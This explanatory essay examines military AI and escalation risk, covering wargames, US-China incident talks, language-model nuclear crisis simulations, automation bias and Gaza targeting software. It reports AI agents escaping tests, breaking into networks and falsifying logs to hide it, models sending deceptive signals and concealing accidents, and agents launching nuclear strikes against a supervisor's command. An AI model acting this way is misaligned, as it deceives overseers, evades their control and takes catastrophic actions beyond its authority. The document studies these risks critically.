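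The misunderstanding could be worse in computer networks. Investigators usually identify an intruder from the network addresses, the tools and the choice of victim. An agent that had escaped from an American company's tests would probably operate from American data centres. If it broke skilfully into a foreign ministry's network, the evidence would point towards an American intelligence service. Denying it would help little, since intelligence services also deny their own break-ins. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal. It also reports that the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide their activity, as an investigator would expect a spy to do.

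Australia is an American ally and OpenAI is a well-known company, so that case was unlikely to lead to a conflict. A similar intrusion into a military network during a crisis might be much more dangerous, particularly if the network also served nuclear forces. The United States, for example, uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe how a state might use AI in a cyberattack on such a space system, and how the victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Their scenario involves an attack that a government ordered, but an unordered one would look the same to the victim, and the attacking state's leaders might not know there was an attack to explain.

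Misreading intent does not always make matters worse. When the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran did not accept that it was an honest mistake. Some historians think its leaders took the attack as a sign that the United States was about to enter their war with Iraq, and that this fear helped persuade them to accept a ceasefire about two weeks later. But no government could responsibly rely on an accident to have that effect.

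### Wargames and survey experiments

No two countries have fought a war with large autonomous forces on both sides, so researchers have relied on games and surveys. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, describes one of the better-known examples, a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. The players acted for countries with both crewed and uncrewed forces, and could set their machines to different levels of autonomy.

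The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed the autonomy settings to show the other side how determined they were. In doing so they deliberately gave up some control, which suggests that commanders will not always want to keep it.

The game supports the claim that such escalation is possible, but gives little indication of how often to expect it. RAND called its report exploratory. It drew on one wargame, with no comparison game in which people approved every action, so the same players might have ended up in a war even without autonomous weapons. Some of the report's other warnings are predictions that the researchers did not test, such as that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals meant to calm a crisis.

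In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg put national security professionals into crisis scenarios in which either a drone or a crewed aircraft had been shot down. The players who lost a drone tended to respond with more restraint. He calls this "remote-controlled restraint" and supports the finding with a survey experiment and short case studies. When a drone is lost, no crew members are killed or captured, so leaders feel less anger and less pressure to retaliate.

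An earlier case seems to fit his finding. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute, saying they might kill 150 people, which would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. American officials told reporters that the United States carried out a cyberattack instead, so the restraint was only partial.

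Lin-Greenberg's evidence is a reason to doubt that removing crews always increases the danger, but it covers only the loss of a machine. If a machine kills a patrol boat's crew without orders, their country loses the same sailors it would have lost in an attack by a crewed aircraft. The aircraft in his scenarios were also remotely piloted, so his players did not have to wonder whether anyone had ordered the flight.

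The restraint may also encourage governments to take more risks. They may send drones where they would not send pilots, and opponents may shoot at drones more readily. If each drone incident is a third as likely to escalate as one with a crewed aircraft, but such incidents happen four times as often, the total risk of escalation rises by a third. RAND's game also suggested that crewed systems may be better at deterring an opponent. A ship with sailors on board may deter an attack because killing them would be hard to ignore.

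In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz asked whether a nuclear threat becomes more believable when a machine would carry it out. A normal threat is easy to doubt because the leader who made it may decide not to start a nuclear war when the time comes. An automated launch system removes, or at least seems to remove, that last decision.

Researchers ran survey experiments on one sample of British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and makes nuclear threats, and the researchers varied whether an automated system backed those threats. Automation could make the threats more credible and increase people's willingness to back down.

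This evidence comes from answers to a hypothetical question, and the members of parliament who took the survey faced no real threat. It does not show that a real government would back down, or that an automated system would be safe. If anything, it suggests that such a system would be dangerous, because the threat is made more credible by the chance that nobody could stop a launch after an error. An armed force that built one to win a crisis would be accepting a greater risk of a nuclear war that nobody ordered.

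The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter that partly automated nuclear retaliation. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. On most accounts, as Horowitz describes them, Perimeter would respond to signs of a nuclear attack by contacting the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. The design left the final step to people and did not use AI.

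People made the decisions in all three studies, unlike in simulations that use language models in place of national leaders. The three studies' results can be reconciled. Losing a machine seems to provoke less retaliation than losing people, whereas giving a machine control over the response can make escalation faster or a threat harder to withdraw.

### Agreements about incidents

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided, and each side's aircraft flew low over the other's ships. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks, and it set up regular meetings where naval officers could review what had gone wrong. It did not limit the number of ships or weapons on either side.

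Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model. It would give countries a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning, and the United States and China could build it on their existing talks about incidents at sea. He also considers the Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, which sixty countries have endorsed, a start on shared norms.

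Such an agreement could make an excuse more believable. If a navy had told its rival months earlier that a certain type of patrol boat could manoeuvre without a crew, the rival would have something to check a later claim of malfunction against. But nobody can see how much autonomy a commander has given a drone in the way a captain can see how close another ship has come. Armed forces also have a good reason to say little, because a detailed warning about how a weapon behaves may help an enemy defeat it. Leys argues that a perfectly predictable weapon is vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy.

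The United States and China have begun a broader and vaguer effort. On 21 September 2026, *Bessent* (2026) from ABC News reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was proposing that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. By 26 September, both governments had announced that they would set up a communication channel for incidents and hold a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

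According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the dialogue and had already held a first session. They are the two countries' chief trade negotiators, not military commanders. The channel could still be useful in a military crisis, but it is quite different from Horowitz's idea or from regular meetings between naval officers.

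The announcement did not say what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. He said both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel. A government cannot warn its rival about an escaped agent if the company responsible has not reported the escape or does not yet know about it.

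By mid-November, few details of the dialogue were public. Bessent said on 10 November that it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

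A communication channel also works only if the other side is willing to answer. After the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. An alert about a rogue AI agent might come at a similarly tense time, and the government receiving it would still have to decide whether it was a real warning or a cover story for a deliberate act.

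Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account says that AI should remain under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained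 how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

Even if both countries kept to Bessent's wording, it would leave out most of the cases that could start an unwanted exchange. A drone firing on a patrol boat is not a major military operation, nor is an agent breaking into a ministry's network. A general could also approve an operation in person and then leave thousands of automatic responses to machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could trigger or escalate a war were still lacking, and that governments should do this work "before paying a terrible price".

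## What language models choose in simulated crises

Researchers can produce the kind of concrete scenarios Liao wants by having language models play national leaders in a made-up crisis and recording what they choose. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues did this in 2024 with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the design. Eight invented countries, all played by copies of the same model, responded to one another over 14 simulated days, each choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict when.

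*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kinds they prefer.

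Max Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, gave language models and human national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Later papers summarise the result differently. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports only that the models' responses can be more aggressive and that they shift when the scenario changes.

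### A tournament of nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went as follows:

1. Each model wrote an assessment of the situation, including how far it could believe its opponent.
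2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It issued a public signal of what it intended to do and separately chose an action, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both actions at once. It then moved a score called "territory" towards the side that had acted more forcefully, and moved it further when the gap between the two actions was wide.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. A side that led by 5 points of territory won outright.

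The program also caused accidents. Whenever a side chose an option numbered 125 or higher, where the nuclear options begin, the program had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, depending on the scenario, and the side that held more territory then won. The win rates, which leave out games that models played against themselves, differed greatly between the two groups.

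| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

### What the 95% figure counts

Accounts of the study differ on whether the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games or only threatened to. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), includes both versions. Its headline applies the figure to signalling, but it quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games.

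In 20 of the 21 games in Payne's paper (95%), both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. A separate measure, also 20 of 21, counts games in which at least one side reached an option numbered 450 or higher, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use.

The 95% figure covers nuclear use but can also include games with only nuclear threats. Options 450, 575 and 725 are nuclear strikes, while 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities. A side that jumped straight to 850 would be counted without having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made one of these threats when the nuclear threshold had not been crossed. If these came from three separate games and neither side used nuclear weapons later, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%.

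The count also includes accidents. The paper's figures show GPT-5.2 reaching all-out nuclear war in 14% of its games, but the model never chose it. It chose 725 once and 950 once, and the program raised both to 1,000, the value for all-out nuclear war. Nuclear weapons went off in most of the games, but not necessarily because a model decided to use them.

A rate per game also sounds higher than other ways of counting the same events. Each model played 14 sides (counting both sides of the game against itself), and 32 of the 42 sides reached 450 or higher, which is 76%. If the two sides in a game behaved independently, at least one would get there in

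1 − (1 − 0.76)² ≈ 94% of games

which is almost exactly what happened. As a share of single decisions, the rate is far lower. The models made about 650 choices, and 28 of those at 450 or above came before the final turn, or about 4%. Even if every final-turn choice had been that high, the share would be only about 11%.

### What a deadline changed

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's median highest move was 175 on the escalation scale (deploying tactical nuclear weapons forward). With a deadline, the median rose to 900, which falls between the scale's two threats against cities. Payne suggests that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 hold back until defeat looked certain, but he adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that this is the cause.

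The samples are tiny, and GPT-5.2 did not face the same mix of opponents in the two groups. Three of its four games without a deadline were against Claude, which won every game it played without one, while five of its eight deadline games were against Gemini, the weakest player overall. The difference in opponents does not explain the reversal, because against Claude alone, GPT-5.2 lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that deadlines mattered. If they made no difference and GPT-5.2's three wins fell at random among those six games, all three would land in the deadline games 1 time in 20.

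The games with deadlines also used different scenarios. They were about scarce minerals, the survival of a regime, a military standoff and fear of a surprise attack, while the games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

A deadline also changes which moves make sense. On the last turn, a player who is behind will lose unless it does something drastic, and nobody can retaliate afterwards because the game is over. In the contest for minerals, GPT-5.2 wrote on the final turn that "there is no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike and won. This is the right move for a player who cares only about winning the game, but in a real war the attacker would still face the consequences, including possible retaliation.

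The deadline effect is therefore weak evidence that a model would recommend a nuclear strike when a real ultimatum expired, but better evidence that a model may pursue a badly framed objective to its logical end, as Falco did with its reward in the simulated dogfights. This should still worry armed forces, because commanders often set deadlines.

### Concessions, bluffs and accidents

None of the models chose one of the eight options for giving ground, even when losing. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but his rules and briefings discouraged concessions. Territory moved towards the more forceful side, so giving ground generally meant losing points. The alliance briefing warned that weakness would set off a cascade of defections to the rival. The briefing about a surprise attack told the models that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In that scenario, Gemini deliberately chose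 all-out nuclear war on turn 4, the only time a model did so in the tournament.

The rules and briefings don't fully explain the models' choices, though, because the models responded to them differently. Claude began one surprise-attack game by returning its forces to their starting positions, reasoning that the intelligence was only moderately reliable. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and went no further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. I think these differences under the same rules are the study's best-supported result, even though each comparison is based on only one or two games.

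Payne also reports deliberate deception. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of force, but in the middle of the ladder, between 200 and 500, it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. According to the paper's turn-by-turn appendix, however, a model saw its opponent's signal only on the following turn, along with the action. A false signal therefore could not mislead the opponent about the move it accompanied and could only affect the sender's reputation, so "deception" is too strong a word for some of these gaps.

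Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, mostly because the rules gave each nuclear-level move a 10% chance of causing one. At that rate, 20 such moves produce at least one accident with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The program notified a model when its own move had been accidental and prompted it to consider saying so, but no model ever told its opponent. The opponents saw only the action and treated it as deliberate.

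India acknowledged its stray 2022 missile after two days. If a model controlled a government's messages and stayed silent, the other side would have even less reason to believe that an incident was accidental. In the game, however, silence could be useful because an opponent who feared an unpredictable enemy might back off. Several of the models' private notes included this reasoning.

### Eight models as advisers

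The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. It casts the model as an adviser. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, the model recommends one of five courses of action to a real nuclear-armed state:

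- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

Jensen and colleagues varied the countries and some of the wording, shuffled the options and ran every prompt five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 responses. When the models escalated, they chose a nuclear option between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of the time. Nearly all of these nuclear choices were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended actual nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, in 1.9% of its answers, although it also chose no escalation more often than any other model (58%).

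The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. This sounds worse than it is, because a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would agree with itself five times in a row on only

0.85⁵ ≈ 44% of prompts

More troubling, on 24% of prompts the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce very different advice. But consistency does not make advice safe. Gemini was the most consistent model, with all five runs agreeing on 72% of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

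The models' choices depended heavily on which country they advised. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when the adviser served North Korea and 10% when it served the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines and an adviser might reasonably take them into account. Changes in wording had less effect. Adding sentences that described an existential threat and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

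A model's behaviour on escalation was also a poor predictor of its behaviour on other issues. For example, the models almost always advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them, but GLM and Gemini advised against cooperating on arms control about 70% of the time.

### Why the two studies' rates cannot be compared

The 95% and the 8 to 23% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that one study found models far more dangerous than the other did.

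| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the model | A leader trying to win | An adviser making a recommendation |
| Countries | Two invented states | Nine real nuclear-armed states |
| Decisions | Many in a row, against an opponent who responds | One, with no consequences |
| Options | 30 | 5 |
| Headline rate | Games in which either side ever reached 450 or higher | Answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use |

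A rate per game and a rate per answer would differ even if the models behaved identically. An average game in the tournament contained about 31 choices. If each had an independent 1% chance of being nuclear use, the share of games with at least one would be

1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 27%

At 2% per choice, it would be 47%. So a model that very rarely recommends nuclear use could still use nuclear weapons in a large share of long crises. This explains part of the gap between the studies, but nobody can tell which of the other differences explains the rest.

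Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 escalation answers as an adviser, but reached 450 or higher in every game as a leader facing a deadline. The model was nominally the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the set-up. Neither figure is GPT-5.2's true rate of choosing nuclear weapons, and there may be no such rate.

### Making models escalate less

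If the set-up matters this much, users may be able to make models more cautious. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, both at the Council on Foreign Relations, tested this by rerunning part of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B. They tried two changes that users can make without technical training.

One was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A language model scores each possible next word, and the temperature *T* determines how strongly it favours the higher scores. If one word is 4 times as likely as another at *T* = 1, then at other temperatures the odds are

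4^(1/*T*) to 1

At *T* = 0.5 they are 16 to 1, and at *T* = 0.01 the model practically always picks the favourite.

The other change added instructions of fewer than 50 words. One version listed findings from research on escalation, and two others told the model to write down private thoughts about its strategy before acting.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (*T* = 1) | 6.37 | – |
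| *T* = 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| *T* = 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Research findings | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Thoughts on balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation instruction. They were already rare without it, at 0.08 per country per run, or about six in total across eight countries and ten runs.

One small model in one scenario is too little evidence for Elbaum and Panter's conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because it had little safety training, but a larger model might not respond in the same way. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so some of the reduction might have come from countries giving in. GPT-5.2, after all, showed restraint in games without a deadline and lost all of them to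 other models.

Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely response even more likely, so it reduces escalation only when that response is calm. If the escalatory word is four times as likely as the calm one, the same low setting makes escalation almost certain. The benchmark's models ran at a temperature of 1, so a lower setting would probably remove some of their inconsistency, but the officer might then get the same bad advice every time.

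The instructions work because models respond to what people tell them, so other prompts can make escalation more likely. A careful staff officer can ask about de-escalation, but one under pressure may write a prompt closer to the surprise-attack briefing.

### From the game to a war

Payne argues that the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945, had little influence on the models, perhaps because they lack human fear. But he is comparing models in a game with leaders in real crises. People in a wargame also know that nobody will die, so a fair comparison would be with people playing the same game. Neither his study nor the benchmark made that comparison. Lamparth's study did, but it had no nuclear options, and the human wargames described earlier had different rules. So it is still unknown whether models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons.

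As a crude baseline, choosing at random from the benchmark's five options would give a nuclear one 40% of the time. All eight models fell below that rate, so they avoided nuclear options to some degree. But only one of the five options involved no escalation, while real leaders can also stall, consult an ally or ask for better intelligence.

Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of a fixed menu of answers on a small sample by adding "None of the above". Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and in 14 of 24 on arms control, where they all proposed conditional cooperation. Across all the scenarios, most of their alternatives resembled a listed option with conditions attached. The menu therefore probably distorts the escalation results less than the arms-control results.

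In the benchmark, changing the country could triple how often models chose nuclear options, so the tournament's results for the invented "State Alpha" and "State Beta" may not apply to the United States or China. The profile of Beta's leader also called him unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, so the script partly accounts for Gemini's talk of using its unpredictable reputation, which Payne likens to Richard Nixon's "madman theory". Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles, which is a reasonable answer to the charge that the script produced everything.

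The models also go out of date. The benchmark already used newer versions of Claude and Gemini than the tournament did, and Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they tested. Armed forces would add their own instructions, documents and software tools, any of which could change the results. The particular percentages will not last, but the finding that choices can vary greatly between models, set-ups and even runs is more likely to hold up, since it appeared in studies of several generations of models.

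### Players and advisers

In the tournament, a model's choice took effect without anyone approving it, so the models had autonomy in the sense used here. But Payne ran no version in which a person reviewed the moves, so his study cannot show what difference autonomy made. The models also picked from a menu, which left them little room for initiative. Most of his findings concern learned behaviour. Nobody wrote a rule telling GPT-5.2 to escalate when it was about to lose, and the same tendency could appear in a memo it wrote for a president. The benchmark's results already concern advice.

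A rare bad choice is more likely to be carried out when no person reviews it. Suppose again that each of 31 choices has a 1% chance of being a nuclear strike. If the model acts by itself, 27% of crises include a strike. If a person reviews each choice and rejects nine out of ten strikes, the figure falls to about 3%. A commander who defers to the model's advice would provide much less protection.

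A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues bears more directly on autonomy because its agents could carry out a forbidden strike, whereas an adviser can only recommend one. They tested agents built on 12 language models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, in simulations. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the agents took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's command, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

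Fujimoto and Benz do not report how often this happened, so their account shows only that it can happen. The safeguard described earlier, software that blocks a command to fire until a person approves it, would have stopped these strikes. The result is therefore a good reason not to rely on written orders alone, and it applies beyond nuclear weapons. Payne points out that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions, but armed forces do plan to give agents other permissions, such as directing drones, and some of the limits on those agents may be only sentences in a prompt.

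## When the machine advises and a human decides

An armed force that doesn't trust software to attack on its own can have it recommend targets and let a person decide. Armed forces often describe their targeting software this way. The arrangement is safer only if the person rejects bad recommendations.

### How advice shapes a decision

Wood and colleagues note that decision-support systems have existed since the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Newer systems learn from data and can recognise vehicles in images, search intercepted messages and rank possible courses of action.

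*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes how an advanced system might work. Analysts ask it for targets in an area. It combines intercepted conversations, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list, and gives each entry a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target, and the system proposes aircraft and weapons. Then new intelligence suggests the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead, and the system offers one with a larger blast radius, along with a new estimate of civilian harm. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer weigh the choice.

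Any of these people could stop the strike, but their decisions depend on what the software shows them. They can't easily consider a target, or a reason for doubt, that its list leaves out. The order matters too, because a team with time to examine 30 of 300 suggestions will probably examine the first 30. The memo gives the example of a system that might put unimportant targets at the top because engineers rewarded it for suggestions that were easy to confirm. And if the estimate of civilian harm is too low, the lawyer may approve a strike she would otherwise have stopped.

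Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the software raised no alarm. The second mistake is harder to study because nothing on the screen marks the moment when the person should have acted.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Respondents had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy.

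1. Respondents practised on five aircraft without time pressure and learned after each one whether they were right.
2. They then judged ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden.
3. After each answer, most received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The survey described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was correct.
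4. They could keep their answer or change it. In some rounds they got no advice and no chance to change.

Respondents changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the rate depended on how much they already knew about AI, which the researchers measured through quiz questions, experience and general familiarity. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Knowing a little about AI seems to make people defer to it more than knowing nothing. But few respondents scored near the top, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable people is less certain than the estimates for those in the middle.

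Skill also affected how often people changed their answers on the AI's advice. Those who got every practice aircraft right did so 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

The 23% includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so it is not an error rate. The average respondent also got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, which is hardly better than chance. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The study is therefore stronger evidence about which people defer more than about whether they defer too much.

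*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) came closer to measuring errors. It gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture, the estimated chance of switching to wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

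Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the matched public sample treated the two almost the same. Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst, so the tendency to accept bad advice was not specific to AI advisers, at least in this task.

The cadets' result is encouraging but depends on only 20 wrong switches. The cadets had volunteered, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. Cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of the practice aircraft correctly against 52% for the public, so they had more reason to trust their own judgment. The gap in wrong switches remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in skill. They suggest that military training explains the gap but accept that they can't prove it.

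The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which it calls algorithm aversion. This figure is probably misleading because the trial count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it, which isn't a sign of distrust. The public sample should have produced about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9), close to the 1,592 trials the study counts.

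Both experiments may underestimate how much officers would defer to the machine, because respondents committed to an answer before they saw the advice. An analyst who receives a target list sees the machine's answer first. An army could follow the experiments and have analysts judge the raw images before they see the recommendation, but this would take up some of the time the software was meant to save.

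### When approval is worth almost nothing

In the earlier calculation, a careful reviewer cut the expected number of wrongful attacks from 20 to 0.25, while one who caught only one error in ten left it at about 7.9. In both cases, the armed force could truthfully say that a human approved every strike.

Even 7.9 is too low for software that recommends targets, because it applies only if the first catch shuts the system down. An analyst who rejects a bad target will usually move on to the next one. The careless reviewer then lets through 18 of the 20, almost as many as would get through with no reviewer.

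More accurate software can make people worse at reviewing its output. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This seems natural, since checking feels pointless when the machine is nearly always right.

Suppose software is wrong about 10% of the targets it recommends, and the analyst who checks them catches half of those errors. Then 5% of its recommendations are mistakes that get through. A new version is wrong only 6% of the time, but the analyst has come to trust it and catches only one error in ten. Now 5.4% get through, slightly more than before. If the new version were wrong only 4% of the time, 3.6% would get through, and the force would be better off despite the less careful checking. To find out which of these situations it is in, an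 armed force has to test the software together with the people who use it.

Requiring human approval can also do harm by making commanders willing to deploy a much less accurate system, even though a nominal reviewer rarely makes a given system more dangerous. Suppose commanders would insist on a 1% error rate for a system that attacks without review, but accept 10% for one that only recommends attacks, because an analyst will check them. If the analyst catches one error in ten, 9% of the recommendations will be errors that get through, nine times the rate for the autonomous system.

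### What is known about Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case of software helping to choose targets, and the main accounts of it conflict. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham drew on sources inside the Israeli military (IDF) to describe the program Lavender in the Israeli magazine +972 (excerpted by Longreads, 2024). *'The machine did it coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), published in the Guardian the same day, reported similar accounts from intelligence sources. The IDF sent the Guardian a written denial.

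| Question | What sources told journalists | What the IDF replied |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | An AI system that marks people as suspected militants | A database that cross-references intelligence, and not a list of people approved for attack |
| How many people did it mark? | 37,000 at one stage | The statement gives no number |
| How carefully did analysts check? | One source said about 20 seconds per target, mostly to confirm that the target was male | Its directives require an independent examination of each target |
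| How often was it wrong? | About 10% of the time | The statement gives no error rate, and denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one |

The two sides agree that analysts consulted a database of information about alleged militants when identifying targets. UPI (2024) reported that an IDF spokesman defended using the database to collect and analyse this information. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

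They disagree about whether the software judged people and whether analysts really checked. On the second question, the IDF's reply describes what its rules require. Even a strict rule can be widely ignored, so the reply doesn't refute a source who says he ignored it. But his account of his own habits doesn't show how the rest of the army behaved.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept, which would make it a different problem from automation bias. If a commander decides that a 10% error rate is acceptable, an analyst who approves doubtful targets is following policy rather than trusting the machine too much, and training him to be more sceptical would change little.

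If the 20-second figure is true, it may still matter less than what the reviewer checks. A check that only confirms the target is male will pass every man the software has wrongly marked, however long the reviewer spends on it.

A hurried check would have been a choice. At 20 seconds per name, one analyst could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour per name, the list would take 18,500 hours, which is about nine years of work for one analyst but less than five weeks for a hundred, and a large army can find a hundred analysts. The software makes long lists possible, but commanders decide how many people check them and how soon they want the results.

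Outside assessments are mostly critical but limited by secrecy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them risked violating the laws of war. According to The Conversation, a tool called "Where's Daddy?" allegedly alerted the military when people marked by Lavender returned home, often to their families. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence suggests the IDF pursued speed over accuracy, but that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

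### What is known about Iran

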